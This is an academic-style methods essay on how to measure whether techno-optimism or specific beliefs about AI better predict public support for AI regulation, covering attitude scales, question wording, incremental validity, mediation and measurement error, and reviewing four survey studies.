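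Beliefs about AI capability can change quickly. When a new sample of 7,613 US adults answered the same questions in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in about a month. This was the largest change in the survey. Researchers should measure beliefs and policy views in the same interview, because the beliefs people report in spring may no longer be the ones behind the policy views they report in autumn.

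Forecasts, unlike attitudes such as "AI is exciting", also turn out to be right or wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had expected AI to advance too slowly. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but also too slow, while company leaders' were mostly a little too optimistic. Researchers who record dated forecasts in a survey can later test whether people whose forecasts failed changed their minds about policy.

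### What AI attitude scales measure

Psychologists have written several scales of attitudes to AI. Using one of them to measure AI beliefs would save work, but most measure how much people like or fear AI.

Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 items, including "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and one about shivering with discomfort at the thought of AI's future uses. People can agree with either without having any view on what AI can do. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026) introduces a ten-item version, tested with 1,406 people in the UK. The shorter version would fit more easily into a policy survey, but it still measures general attitudes.

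The five-item Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) contains more predictions. Two items form an acceptance score and three form a fear score. They include separate statements that AI will benefit humankind, that it will destroy humankind and that it will cause job losses. Grassini objects in *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* that such extreme statements may miss the mixed views many people hold. The fear score also combines very different beliefs. Someone who is certain of job losses but dismisses extinction can get the same score as someone who moderately fears both, although the two would probably want different laws.

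Stein and colleagues' ATTARI-12 scale combines items about thoughts, feelings and behavior into a single score. But Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. If the ATTARI-12 score predicted support for a pause, a researcher couldn't tell whether beliefs or feelings were responsible. Gnambs et al. (2025) developed a nine-item scale with three items each on work, healthcare and education, which at least shows in which of these areas people approve of AI. Its measurement model held across sex, age, education and employment status among 1,083 Germans.

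Grassini's own scale shows how the search for reliability can remove the most relevant item. It began with five statements, which people rated from 1 to 10:

- AI will improve my life.
- AI will improve my work.
- I will use AI in the future.
- AI is a threat to humans.
- AI is positive for humanity.

Among 230 UK adults, the reversed threat item correlated only 0.15 to 0.34 with the others. Grassini dropped it, and alpha rose from 0.83 to 0.90. The remaining four items formed a single factor that also fitted the answers of 300 US adults. But the belief that AI threatens humans is the one in this list most directly relevant to regulation, and three of the four remaining items are about the respondent's own life, work and plans. The two items about society in Anderberg and colleagues' TechPH were dropped in much the same way. A weak correlation with the other items is a good reason to score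 an item separately, but the item may still be useful.

In the UK sample, the scale's score correlated 0.48 with positive attitudes to technology and −0.30 with negative ones, so liking AI is related to liking technology but is not the same thing. Before answering, participants read about uses of AI such as virtual assistants, streaming recommendations and grammar checkers. These examples give people little reason to call AI a threat, which may have affected the answers.

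The AI Attitudes Inventory is broader. Its developers tested 96 statements, many adapted from questionnaires about robots, on 604 US adults in January 2024. When they tried to build a single scale, only 14 statements remained, all of them positive. They then analyzed positive and negative statements separately and kept eight of each. Scores on the two resulting scales correlated at only −0.29. People rated their agreement with every statement, so a tendency to agree regardless of content may have weakened this correlation. People with more symptoms of depression, anxiety or stress scored slightly higher on both scales, as they would if they agreed more readily.

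Some of the inventory's items come close to beliefs about benefit or harm, for example that AI could improve healthcare or lead to a loss of privacy. But its developers removed a statement that AI can create new forms of interaction because it seemed to express a fact instead of a positive or negative attitude. That was sensible for an attitude scale, because a good item has to separate people who like AI from people who don't, and a neutral forecast won't. This is also why such scales contain so few beliefs about capability.

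Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority of questions in AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, concern the cognitive side of attitudes, or what people think about AI. But this category covers evaluations as well as knowledge, so a question about whether AI is good for society would count.

An attitude scale is still worth including as a third predictor, alongside techno-optimism and the specific beliefs. If it replaced the beliefs, it would probably predict policy views well, but for the uninteresting reason that people who like AI tend to say it should be encouraged. The six beliefs should also not be combined into one score, because people who make the same high forecast can favor opposite policies depending on what else they believe. A low alpha across the six questions would therefore not be a problem.

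### Wording a policy question

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked whether AI should be "carefully managed". This is hard to disagree with, because disagreeing implies that AI should be managed carelessly. The question also doesn't specify who would manage AI, so people who trust AI companies to supervise themselves and people who want the government to shut those companies down can both agree.

"Regulated by the government" fixes the second problem, but answers also depend on people's opinion of the government. Dreksler and colleagues found that people generally supported both careful management and regulation, but trust in governments was often not high, and trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to moderate. According to 新智元, 71% of respondents in Anthropic's large US survey wanted someone to oversee AI, while 15% trusted AI companies to do it. A techno-optimist who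 distrusts the government might accept careful management and reject government regulation. A researcher who used only the regulation wording could therefore mistake distrust of government for an effect of techno-optimism. To see how much this matters, the researcher could give each wording to a random half of the sample or ask a separate question about trust in government.

Both phrases are also vague about what the rules would be. A better question names a power and who would hold it, for example, "Should the government be able to stop a company from releasing an AI model that fails a safety test?"

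Agree-or-disagree answers also invite agreement bias. Researchers can avoid most of it by writing answers specific to each question, such as "many more rules", "a few more", "about the same as now", "a few fewer" and "many fewer".

Trade-off questions make people choose between two things they want. Many adults in AP-NORC's poll must have rated both government control of AI and technological innovation as highly important, and only a trade-off question could show which they would give up. But "safety or innovation?" is too abstract, because both words sound good and people can imagine giving up as much or as little as they like. A better question is whether companies should have to pass safety tests before releasing new AI models, even if this delayed medical discoveries made with those models by a year.

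The two sides of a trade-off question have to differ in only one respect. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked Americans to choose between two statements. In the first, AI replaces people in most tasks and undermines their sense of purpose. In the second, it frees them from most routine tasks and lets them find greater purpose. The split was 64% to 36%. But the first statement describes a much more capable AI, so some people may have chosen according to how much they expected AI to do. A policy question has the same fault if one side assumes that regulation delays new medicines and the respondent doesn't believe it. It helps to ask people to suppose that the delay would happen, and researchers can then ask whether they thought it realistic.

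Most people have probably never heard of any given AI bill, so although asking about a named bill seems closer to real politics, their answers will depend on how the interviewer describes it or which party they think is behind it. Bills also combine policies. Someone asked about a law like the one Amodei proposed might support the testing but oppose the limit on speed, and a single answer couldn't show both. Researchers can ask about each provision separately, and show the bill's name and sponsors to a random half of the sample to see how much they affect support.

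A researcher might also measure behavior, for example by inviting respondents to sign a real petition or write to a legislator. This takes more effort than stating an opinion, so people who sign presumably care about the issue. Those who don't sign may be opposed, busy or unwilling to give their names. Signing therefore reflects political activity as well as policy views, and a survey should ask about both.

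### When nearly everyone agrees

A question that almost everyone answers in the same way limits how well anything can predict the answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people favor legal rules for AI, and a techno-optimism score divides the sample into 500 optimists and 500 skeptics. The relationship is strongest if all 100 opponents of rules are optimists. In that case 100% of skeptics and 80% of optimists favor rules, a difference of 0.20. To turn this difference into a correlation, multiply it by the standard deviation of an even split, which is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and divide by the standard deviation of a 90–10 split, which is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30:

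0.20 × 0.50 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33.

Techno-optimism would explain at most 11% of the variance, even if every opponent were an optimist. More generally, if a share *p* of the sample favors a policy and *p* is at least one half, the correlation between support for it and a predictor that splits the sample evenly cannot exceed √((1 − *p*) / *p*).

| Share in favor | Highest possible correlation | Highest possible *R²* |
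|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.82 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 43% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.23 | 5% |

Part of the problem comes from splitting the predictor into two groups. A finely graded techno-optimism score with a bell-shaped distribution could correlate up to about 0.58 with the 90–10 question. That limit is still low, and real correlations fall well below it. If people's underlying support for rules also had a bell-shaped distribution and correlated at 0.40 with the score, the observed correlation would be about 0.23 for a yes-or-no question that 90% answered yes, and about 0.32 for one that split the sample evenly.

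This can mislead a researcher who compares policies. Techno-optimism might seem to predict views on a pause better than views on regulation only because people were more evenly divided about a pause. Comparing how well dispositions and beliefs predict answers to the same question is less of a problem, because the same limit applies to both, but both will look unimportant.

Graded answers restore some of the variation. Suppose that of the same 1,000 people, 450 strongly favor rules, 450 somewhat favor them, 70 somewhat oppose them and 30 strongly oppose them. With answers scored from 4 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.73. The relationship with techno-optimism is now strongest if all the strong supporters are skeptics. The skeptics then average 3.90 and the optimists 2.74, and the highest possible correlation is

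(3.90 − 2.74) × 0.50 / 0.73 ≈ 0.79.

The limit has risen from 0.33 to 0.79, though no one's opinion has changed, because the question now distinguishes among the 900 supporters. Some of the new variation may come from people who habitually say "strongly" about everything. A more concrete alternative is to ask how long a delay people would accept for safety tests, with answers from "none" through "a month" and "a year" to "as long as it takes". Adding a trade-off to the question can also raise the limit, even with only two answers. If mentioning a year's delay to medical discoveries cut support from 90% to 60%, the limit would rise to 0.82.

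### Asking about acceleration

By contrast, few people say yes to questions about speeding AI up. Only 8% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. A predictor that splits the sample evenly can't correlate above 0.29 with that answer, and petitions that few respondents sign have a similar limit.

Saying that AI is developing too slowly is also a judgment about pace, and doesn't imply support for any particular policy. A survey item on acceleration should name an action and its downside. For example, researchers could ask whether the government should approve data centers faster even if local electricity prices rise, or spend more on computing power for AI even if other research gets less. They could also ask whether it should remove a specific safety requirement so that companies can release models sooner. The first two items are about government support for AI and the third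 is about deregulation, and people who want one may well reject the other.

Developing more powerful AI is different from using existing AI more widely. A doctor might want hospitals to adopt today's systems quickly but want companies to wait before building stronger ones. If a survey item only mentioned "faster progress in AI", her answer would depend on which of the two she had in mind.

A survey item about AI policy should leave out reasons for the policy. For example, "The US should speed up AI to stay ahead of China" also measures fear of China. Respondents can give their reasons in a separate question afterward. Questions about a pause should also leave out reasons, and should specify which systems the pause would cover, how long it would last and whether other countries would have to pause too.

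### Weakly held opinions

Many people have never thought about whether the government should license AI models, but most will answer if asked. Suppose 30% of respondents in effect toss a coin on a question that splits the sample evenly, and techno-optimism correlates at 0.40 with the answers of the rest. The correlation in the whole sample would be about 0.28.

Not everyone without an opinion answers at random, though. Some people may respond to an unfamiliar policy with their general feeling about technology, much as Hepler and Albarracín's students seem to have done with the imaginary microwave oven. Techno-optimism might then predict weak opinions better than firm ones, while beliefs about AI might predict firm opinions better. Without measuring how firmly people hold their opinions, a researcher could conclude that techno-optimism shapes considered views on policy when it only shapes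 answers to unfamiliar questions.

The simplest check is a "don't know" option. In Sacher and colleagues' survey of the public, 12% to 21% chose it, and without it they would have had to guess or skip the question. But some people choose "don't know" to avoid effort, and others give an opinion even when they have thought little about the subject, so it helps to ask afterward how certain people are and how important the issue is to them.

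A counterargument is a stricter test of how firmly someone holds an opinion. After someone supports mandatory safety tests, the interviewer can mention that tests might help large companies by burdening small ones, and ask whether they still support them. Opponents should hear a similarly strong argument for the tests. People who switch after a single sentence probably didn't hold their first view very firmly, though they may have switched because the argument was new to them and good.

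Asking the same people the same question a few weeks later gives the most direct evidence of how firm their opinions are, provided there was no major AI news in between. A researcher can also ask about a bill that doesn't exist and count how many people take a position on it, as long as the researcher tells them at the end that it isn't real. With any of these measures, the researcher can estimate the effects of techno-optimism and AI beliefs separately for people with firm and weak opinions. Estimates for the whole sample are still necessary, because people with firm opinions are likely to be more interested in politics and better informed about AI than everyone else.

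## Comparing how well dispositions and beliefs predict

Techno-optimism and beliefs about AI are probably correlated, so a researcher can't compare them just by checking which correlates more strongly with policy views. Part of either one's correlation with those views may be due to the other. Researchers usually separate them by measuring *incremental validity*, which is how much a predictor improves prediction when added to a model that already includes the other predictors.

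A hypothetical survey of 1,000 people illustrates the method. Each person has scores for techno-optimism, perceived risk from AI, and support for regulating AI. Support for regulation correlates −0.25 with techno-optimism and 0.45 with perceived risk, and the two predictors correlate −0.50 with each other. For now, we assume that all three scores are free of random error.

### Adding the predictors in both orders

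Researchers make the comparison with regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. In the hierarchical version, which the university textbook *psychological research methods workbook* describes, they add predictors in an order fixed beforehand and record how much *R²* rises at each step. For techno-optimism and AI beliefs, the steps are:

1. Predict support for regulation from background variables such as age, education and party.
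2. Add techno-optimism and record the rise in *R²*.
3. Add beliefs about AI and record the further rise.
4. Return to the first step and add the beliefs before techno-optimism.

Hunsley and Meyer, in *The incremental validity of psychological testing and assessment*, list the order in which predictors are entered among the issues that can affect such results. The example shows how much that order matters. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the three correlations as already adjusted for background variables, so *R²* is a share of the differences those variables leave unexplained.

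| Order | *R²* from the first predictor | Added by the second | Total *R²* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, then risk | 0.0625 | 0.1408 | 0.2033 |
| Risk, then optimism | 0.2025 | 0.0008 | 0.2033 |

Techno-optimism explains about 6% of the variation in AI policy views if it is added to the model before perceived risk, and about 0.1% if it is added after. Perceived risk can explain almost everything that techno-optimism can. A researcher who reported only one order would therefore credit techno-optimism with either all of that overlap or none of it.

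Regression also gives each predictor a *standardized coefficient*, which is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted outcome changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. With two predictors, the coefficients are

optimism: (−0.25 − (−0.50 × 0.45)) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ −0.03

risk: (0.45 − (−0.50 × −0.25)) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.43.

People who think AI is riskier are much more likely to support regulation than equally optimistic people who think it is less risky. Greater optimism predicts only slightly lower support when perceived risk is held constant.

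Finally, researchers should report accuracy on held-out respondents, whose answers they did not use to choose the weights. Regression fits chance patterns along with real ones, so *R²* is too high in the sample used to choose the weights. *Description, prediction and causation* describes an extreme demonstration with 100 cases and 51 unrelated random variables. Using 50 of the variables to predict the other one gave an *R²* of 0.60, although the true value was zero.

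A common remedy is ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the sample into ten parts, fits the model on nine, predicts the answers in the tenth, and repeats this for each part. The held-out *R²* is one minus the ratio of the model's squared prediction errors to the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone. It is negative when the model predicts worse than that average does. *Putting Psychology to the Test* compares the two kinds of *R²* at many sites that ran the same experiment on sunk costs, and finds that the two values often differ widely.

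A model with two predictors and 1,000 respondents won't overfit much, but adding a column of random numbers would still raise *R²* by about 0.0008 on average. In the example, that is as much as techno-optimism really adds to a model that already includes perceived risk. With a total *R²* of 0.203, the typical error in predicting support for regulation among held-out respondents would be 0.89 standard deviations, compared with 1 from guessing the average every time.

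### Broad attitudes and single policies

Earlier research gives a reason to expect beliefs about AI to predict views on AI policy better than techno-optimism does. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed studies of whether attitudes predict what people do and concluded that the relationship is strong only when the two measures correspond closely, at least in their target and the action involved. This became known as the principle of compatibility, which holds that an attitude best predicts things that are as specific or as general as itself. According to *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, for example, "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" predicts registration much better than "I support organ donation" does.

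Support for licensing AI models is an attitude about a target, AI, and an action, government licensing. Techno-optimism matches neither, and perceived AI risk matches only the target. A belief that licensing would prevent AI accidents matches both, so it should predict support better than either of them. But asking about that belief comes close to asking about the policy itself, so matching the predictor too closely to the outcome creates item overlap.

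The principle also favors broad attitudes. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town, then gave them chances to act on those attitudes over the next eight months. General attitudes correlated only 0.29 on average with single actions, but 0.62 with an index that combined them. Any one action depends on many things besides a person's attitude, such as whether they were busy that day, and these other influences tend to cancel out when the actions are added together.

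The same should happen with techno-optimism and an index of policies. Suppose the hypothetical survey also asks about regulating nine other technologies, such as gene editing and social media. Techno-optimism correlates −0.25 with support for regulating each of the ten, and support for regulating any one technology correlates 0.20 with support for regulating any other. The correlation between techno-optimism and the whole index is then

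10 × (−0.25) / √(10 + 90 × 0.20) ≈ −0.47.

Perceived AI risk still correlates 0.45 with support for regulating AI. If it is related to the other nine policies only because of its link with techno-optimism, it correlates −0.50 × −0.25 = 0.125 with each of them. Its correlation with the index is

(0.45 + 9 × 0.125) / √28 ≈ 0.30.

| Outcome | Optimism's coefficient | Risk's coefficient | Optimism adds to risk | Risk adds to optimism |
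|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Regulating ten technologies | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.005 |

The results are nearly opposite, although the people and their opinions are the same. This suggests testing whether beliefs about AI predict views on a single AI policy better than techno-optimism does, and whether techno-optimism is the better predictor of an index of policies on many technologies, as we should expect in both cases. An index of ten AI policies wouldn't work for the second test because all ten are about AI.

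If techno-optimism predicts better than beliefs about AI in the second test, the result would be weaker evidence for techno-optimism than it appears, because beliefs about AI are too narrow for that outcome. A fairer comparison would use perceived risk averaged over all ten technologies, which might well predict the outcome better than techno-optimism does. Surveys have room for such questions. Before asking about AI, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked respondents to weigh the risks and benefits of five other technologies, including vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food.

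Some evidence conflicts with the compatibility principle. *(Mis)matched direct and moderating relationships among pro-environmental attitudes, environmental efficacy* (Miller and Rice, 2024) uses data on 11,000 people in 11 countries to compare models whose measures were all specific or all general with models that mixed the two. Miller and Rice expected matching to help, but two of the mixed models explained the most variance. The differences were slight, and the classification is debatable. It counts private acts such as recycling as specific and public acts such as signing a petition as general, but signing a petition is as specific an act as recycling. The result is still a reason to test the principle rather than assume it, especially for policy opinions, since most of the research behind it concerns behavior.

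### When a disposition works through beliefs

Despite the increment of only 0.001, techno-optimism could still affect support for regulation by changing how much risk people see in AI. If it had no other effect on support (complete mediation), the correlation between techno-optimism and support for regulation should be the product of the two links, −0.50 × 0.45 = −0.225. The correlation in the example is −0.25, and with 1,000 respondents a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

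Statisticians divide the total relationship into an indirect part, which runs through the mediator, and a direct part, which doesn't. The indirect part is the link from techno-optimism to risk multiplied by risk's coefficient:

−0.50 × 0.433 ≈ −0.217.

The direct effect is techno-optimism's own coefficient, −0.033, and adding the indirect effect gives a total of −0.25. On this interpretation, about 87% of techno-optimism's effect runs through perceived risk. Making people one standard deviation more optimistic about technology would lower their support for regulation by a quarter of a standard deviation, even though techno-optimism adds almost no predictive power to a model that already includes perceived risk.

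Research on behavior gives an example of a variable that adds little to a prediction once other variables are included, but is still a good target for intervention. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined meta-analyses covering 239 tests of whether attitudes predict changes in behavior. The average partial correlation was 0.14, and it fell to 0.04 when they controlled for people's intentions. Attitudes seem to affect behavior mainly by shaping what people intend to do. Yet they also cite a review in which interventions aimed at attitudes were among the most effective at changing behavior.

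Whether a small increment matters therefore depends on the purpose. Kelley and Maxwell (2018) note that the same regression equation can serve prediction or explanation. A campaign that only wants to predict who supports a bill can leave techno-optimism out if it already knows what people think of AI's risks. A researcher who wants to know why some people see those risks and others don't should include it.

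These numbers can't establish mediation, however. They would fit just as well if people first formed a view of AI's dangers and then generalized it to all technology. In that case, perceived risk would cause both low techno-optimism and support for regulation, and making people more optimistic about technology wouldn't change their policy views. The correlation between techno-optimism and policy views would still be −0.225. Distrust of large companies could also lower techno-optimism and raise perceived risk, with the same result. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume in their model that values shape opinions of AI and not the reverse. They acknowledge that models with different causal directions can fit the same data, and they justify their assumption mainly by theory. Experiments can test the direction of causation more directly.

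The order of the questions may also affect how strong the mediation looks. *Exploring the role of positive direct experience*, a Swiss study of low-flow showerheads, cites research in which general attitudes predicted specific ones especially well when people had the general attitude in mind first. Asking about technology before AI keeps the AI questions from affecting the techno-optimism score, but it may lead people to match their answers about AI to what they have just said. A researcher can measure this effect by reversing the order for a random half of the sample.

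### How a badly measured belief makes the disposition look important

Now suppose that people's opinions are the same, but the survey measures perceived risk with a vaguer question whose reliability is 0.60. Random error multiplies each of perceived risk's correlations by √0.60, or about 0.77, so its correlation with support for regulation falls from 0.45 to 0.35, and its correlation with techno-optimism weakens from −0.50 to −0.39. Techno-optimism's correlation with support for regulation stays at −0.25.

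| | Risk measured without error | Risk measured with reliability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism's coefficient | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Risk's coefficient | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Optimism adds to risk | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Risk adds to optimism | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Total *R²* | 0.203 | 0.137 |

Techno-optimism's increment is now almost 19 times as large, and its coefficient is more than four standard errors from zero. This is because people who gave the same answer to the vague question don't all see the same risk. The optimists among them tend to see less than the pessimists do, so the techno-optimism score contains some of the information about risk that the question didn't capture. The researcher, however, would probably report that techno-optimism predicts support for regulation "over and above" beliefs about AI.

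*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this fault with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales therefore seemed to predict deaths regardless of the heat. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious relationship in 92% of cases.

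A larger sample makes this problem worse. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, which here means concluding that a predictor adds something when it doesn't. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the real chance for 3,000 people when the predictor correlates 0.3 with the control variable and the control variable correlates 0.3 with the outcome. It was 16% if both measures had a reliability of 0.80 and 48% if both had a reliability of 0.40. With 30,000 people and correlations of 0.2, the chances at those same reliabilities were 25% and 76%. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows but the bias doesn't, so a larger survey makes researchers more confident in a result that comes from poor measurement.

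Two scales that measure the same thing can also look like separate influences. If both have a reliability of 0.80 and what they measure correlates 0.50 with the outcome, then in a sample of 300 there is a better than 65% chance that both will be statistically significant in the same regression. So if techno-skepticism and fear of AI both predict support for regulation, that alone doesn't prove that they are different attitudes.

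O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to make a fair comparison. Their full model had an *R²* of 0.201 for support for government regulation of AI. This fell to 0.084 when they removed the effects of four broad values, one of which was techno-skepticism, but only to 0.190 when they removed the effects of perceived benefit on policy views. The drop was much larger for values, but the researchers measured each value with four items and corrected for error, while they measured perceived benefit to oneself and to society with one question each and no correction. They also left perceived risk out of the model, although believing that AI is dangerous is a more obvious reason to want it regulated than believing that it is useless.

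Those differences also aren't ordinary increments in *R²*. Removing perceived benefit raised the *R²* for support for using AI from 0.470 to 0.774, whereas removing a predictor from an ordinary regression never improves the fit. This can happen in a model that estimates many relationships at once, because forcing some of them to zero changes the estimates of the others.

### Correcting for error with latent variables

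Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modeling as a remedy. The researcher treats the belief as a latent variable, meaning a factor behind several answers, and counts the rest of the variation in those answers as error. The model then estimates how the latent variables relate to the outcome.

With a single question, the data can't reveal how much of the variation is error, so the researcher has to assume a reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of values. In the hypothetical survey, where the true reliability of the risk question is 0.60, the results would be:

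| Assumed reliability of the risk question | Optimism's coefficient | Risk's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The estimate is correct if the assumed figure is correct. If the figure is too high, some of the bias remains, and if it is too low, techno-optimism's coefficient changes sign. Risk has the larger coefficient whichever figure is used, but any claim that techno-optimism adds predictive power of its own depends on the researcher's guess.

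Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 adults who had completed two rival personality questionnaires, each with a measure of agreeableness. Each measure predicted illegal drug use after controlling for the other only if both had reliabilities of at least 0.92. The reliabilities estimated from the individual items were 0.73 and 0.79, so the results no longer showed that the measures were distinct.

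Latent variables correct only for random error, so agreement bias still needs a separate factor. The correction also assumes that the questions measure the right thing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* criticizes similar corrections in research on intelligence tests for making this assumption. Asking three or four good questions about AI risk is better than asking one and correcting the answers statistically afterward.

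### Sample size

The correction also makes estimates less precise. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a predictor's own contribution when the predictor overlaps heavily with a control variable. To detect a small contribution (a partial correlation of 0.1), a study needed about 800 people if the control variable had no error, 1,600 if its reliability was 0.80, and well into the tens of thousands if its reliability was 0.40. When the overlap was small, 800 to 1,000 people were enough in all three cases.

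Even with perfect measures, detecting techno-optimism's increment of 0.0008 in the example would take about 7,500 people. Checking whether the increment could be large enough to matter is more useful than showing that it is not exactly zero. With 1,000 people and perfect measures, the 95% confidence interval for techno-optimism's coefficient runs from about −0.10 to 0.03, so its increment is probably below 0.01.

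Sample size also affects mediation tests. Yi and co-authors studied whether intentions carry all of the effect of attitudes on behavior. They found that the answer depended partly on how reliably researchers measured intentions and on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. The Toronto study's sample was too small to detect a real effect reliably, which is one reason to doubt its claim of mediation.

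A related mistake is to say that beliefs predict better because their coefficient is significant and techno-optimism's isn't. Westfall and Yarkoni found that when two predictors are in fact equally strong, this reasoning can produce a false positive rate of 50% to 65% at some sample sizes. The researcher should test the difference between the coefficients' absolute values and report a confidence interval for it.

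### Dominance analysis and preregistration

Some researchers want a single figure for each predictor's importance that doesn't depend on the order of entry. Dominance analysis provides one by averaging a predictor's increments over models that contain different combinations of the other predictors. With two predictors, this is simply the average of going first and going second:

optimism: (0.0625 + 0.0008) / 2 ≈ 0.032

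risk: (0.2025 + 0.1408) / 2 ≈ 0.172.

These add up to the total *R²* of 0.203, so techno-optimism is assigned 16% of the explained variance and risk 84%. Dominance analysis is most useful with many correlated predictors, such as six separate beliefs about AI, because there are too many possible orders to report each one. But it divides predictive power without considering what causes what. If techno-optimism works only through perceived risk, its direct effect is zero, and the 16% measures neither that nor its total effect. Measurement error also distorts the shares. With the vague risk question, techno-optimism's share would rise to 28%.

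Researchers have many choices in how to make this comparison. Six beliefs can form 63 different sets of predictors, which gives 189 possible comparisons across three policy questions, even before background variables are chosen. A researcher who hopes that dispositions will predict better than beliefs can probably find a combination in which they do. Preregistration, publishing the plan before analyzing the data, makes this harder. The plan should name the items in each score, the policy question, the background variables, the correction for error, and the smallest increment that would count as important.

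O'Shaughnessy and colleagues preregistered their survey, their model and their standards for judging its fit. They listed their departures from the plan and labeled an additional analysis of computing students as exploratory. They kept inattentive respondents in the main results and separately reported the results without them. Preregistration doesn't fix a poor measure of belief, but it lets readers see that the researchers didn't choose the measure after seeing the results.

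### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did the researchers report each predictor's increment in both orders, or only in the order that suited their argument?
- Did they measure techno-optimism and AI beliefs about equally well, and did they correct for the error in both?
- Do any questions in either predictor nearly repeat the policy question?
- Is the outcome one AI policy, which favors AI beliefs, or a set of policies on many technologies, which favors techno-optimism?
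- Did people disagree enough about the policy for anything to predict their answers?
- Did the researchers test the difference between the predictors directly and check accuracy on held-out respondents?
- If techno-optimism added little, did they consider that it might work through beliefs? If they claimed that it does, what evidence do they have of the direction?
- Did they choose the measures and the model before they saw the results?

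## What predicts support for regulating AI

A fair test would measure techno-optimism, beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, and support for regulation in the same people. The four studies that come closest each include some of these measures but not all.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed Americans in April and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a German telephone survey from June 2023. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's study of Americans probably dates from 2024. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) has the newest data, from seven countries in December 2025.

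| Study | People surveyed | General attitude to technology | Beliefs about AI | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | 3,524 US adults, 2021 | Techno-skepticism, with three other values | Benefit to self and society | Both hypotheses, but without beliefs about risk |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over, 2023 | None | Several, including ease of life and loss of control | The belief hypothesis |
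| Zilinsky and Zeitzoff | Two US samples, about 2024 | Anti-technology scale, partly about AI | Mixed into the scale | Neither hypothesis cleanly |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries, 2025 | None | Risk or opportunity, predictability | The belief hypothesis |

The oldest study is therefore the only one with a scale of general attitudes toward technology that leaves AI out. The closest measure in the newest study is trust in technology companies, but a person can distrust those companies and still expect technology to do a great deal of good.

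### General attitudes to technology

In the 2021 survey, broad values explained much more of the variance in support for government regulation than perceived benefit did. Taken at face value, the drops in *R²* in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model mean that the four values add about 12 percentage points to the variance explained, and perceived benefit adds about one. The model also included background characteristics such as age and politics.

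Besides techno-skepticism, the values are individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (wanting more equality between groups) and risk aversion. The four are unlikely to contribute equally, but if they did, techno-skepticism would account for about 3 percentage points, still more than perceived benefit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues link support for governing AI to political orientation and individualism, which they think reflect people's preferences about regulation in general. In their conclusions, they single out techno-skepticism only as a predictor of lower support for *using* AI.

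Individualism also nearly overlaps with the question about regulating AI, since people who want less interference from society will probably want less government regulation of AI, whatever they think of technology. But this can't be the whole explanation. *R²* also fell sharply without the values, from 0.235 to 0.090, for the question on careful management, which didn't mention the government.

Agreement bias may explain part of the drop. The items for individualism, egalitarianism and techno-skepticism each ran in one direction only, so people who readily agree with statements would score high on all three. Two results suggest this happened. Individualism and egalitarianism usually pull in opposite directions, but both predicted that people would expect more personal benefit from AI. They were also much less negatively correlated among the public than among the computing students, until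 the researchers excluded inattentive respondents. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explain the first result differently, suggesting that egalitarians may hope automated systems will weaken social hierarchies. Excluding inattentive respondents made little difference to the main results, so careless agreement probably doesn't explain most of the 12 points.

The two drops in *R²* are hard to compare for another reason. The researchers removed the values by setting 20 paths to zero, including those from values to perceived benefit, but removed perceived benefit by setting only six to zero. They then re-estimated each reduced model, and neither fitted well on the comparative fit index. Because the model left an unusually large residual for using AI, they also advise caution about *R²* for that outcome, which oddly rose when they removed perceived benefit. The results support the conclusion that the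 four values together matter more than perceived benefit, but do not give a precise estimate of how much more.

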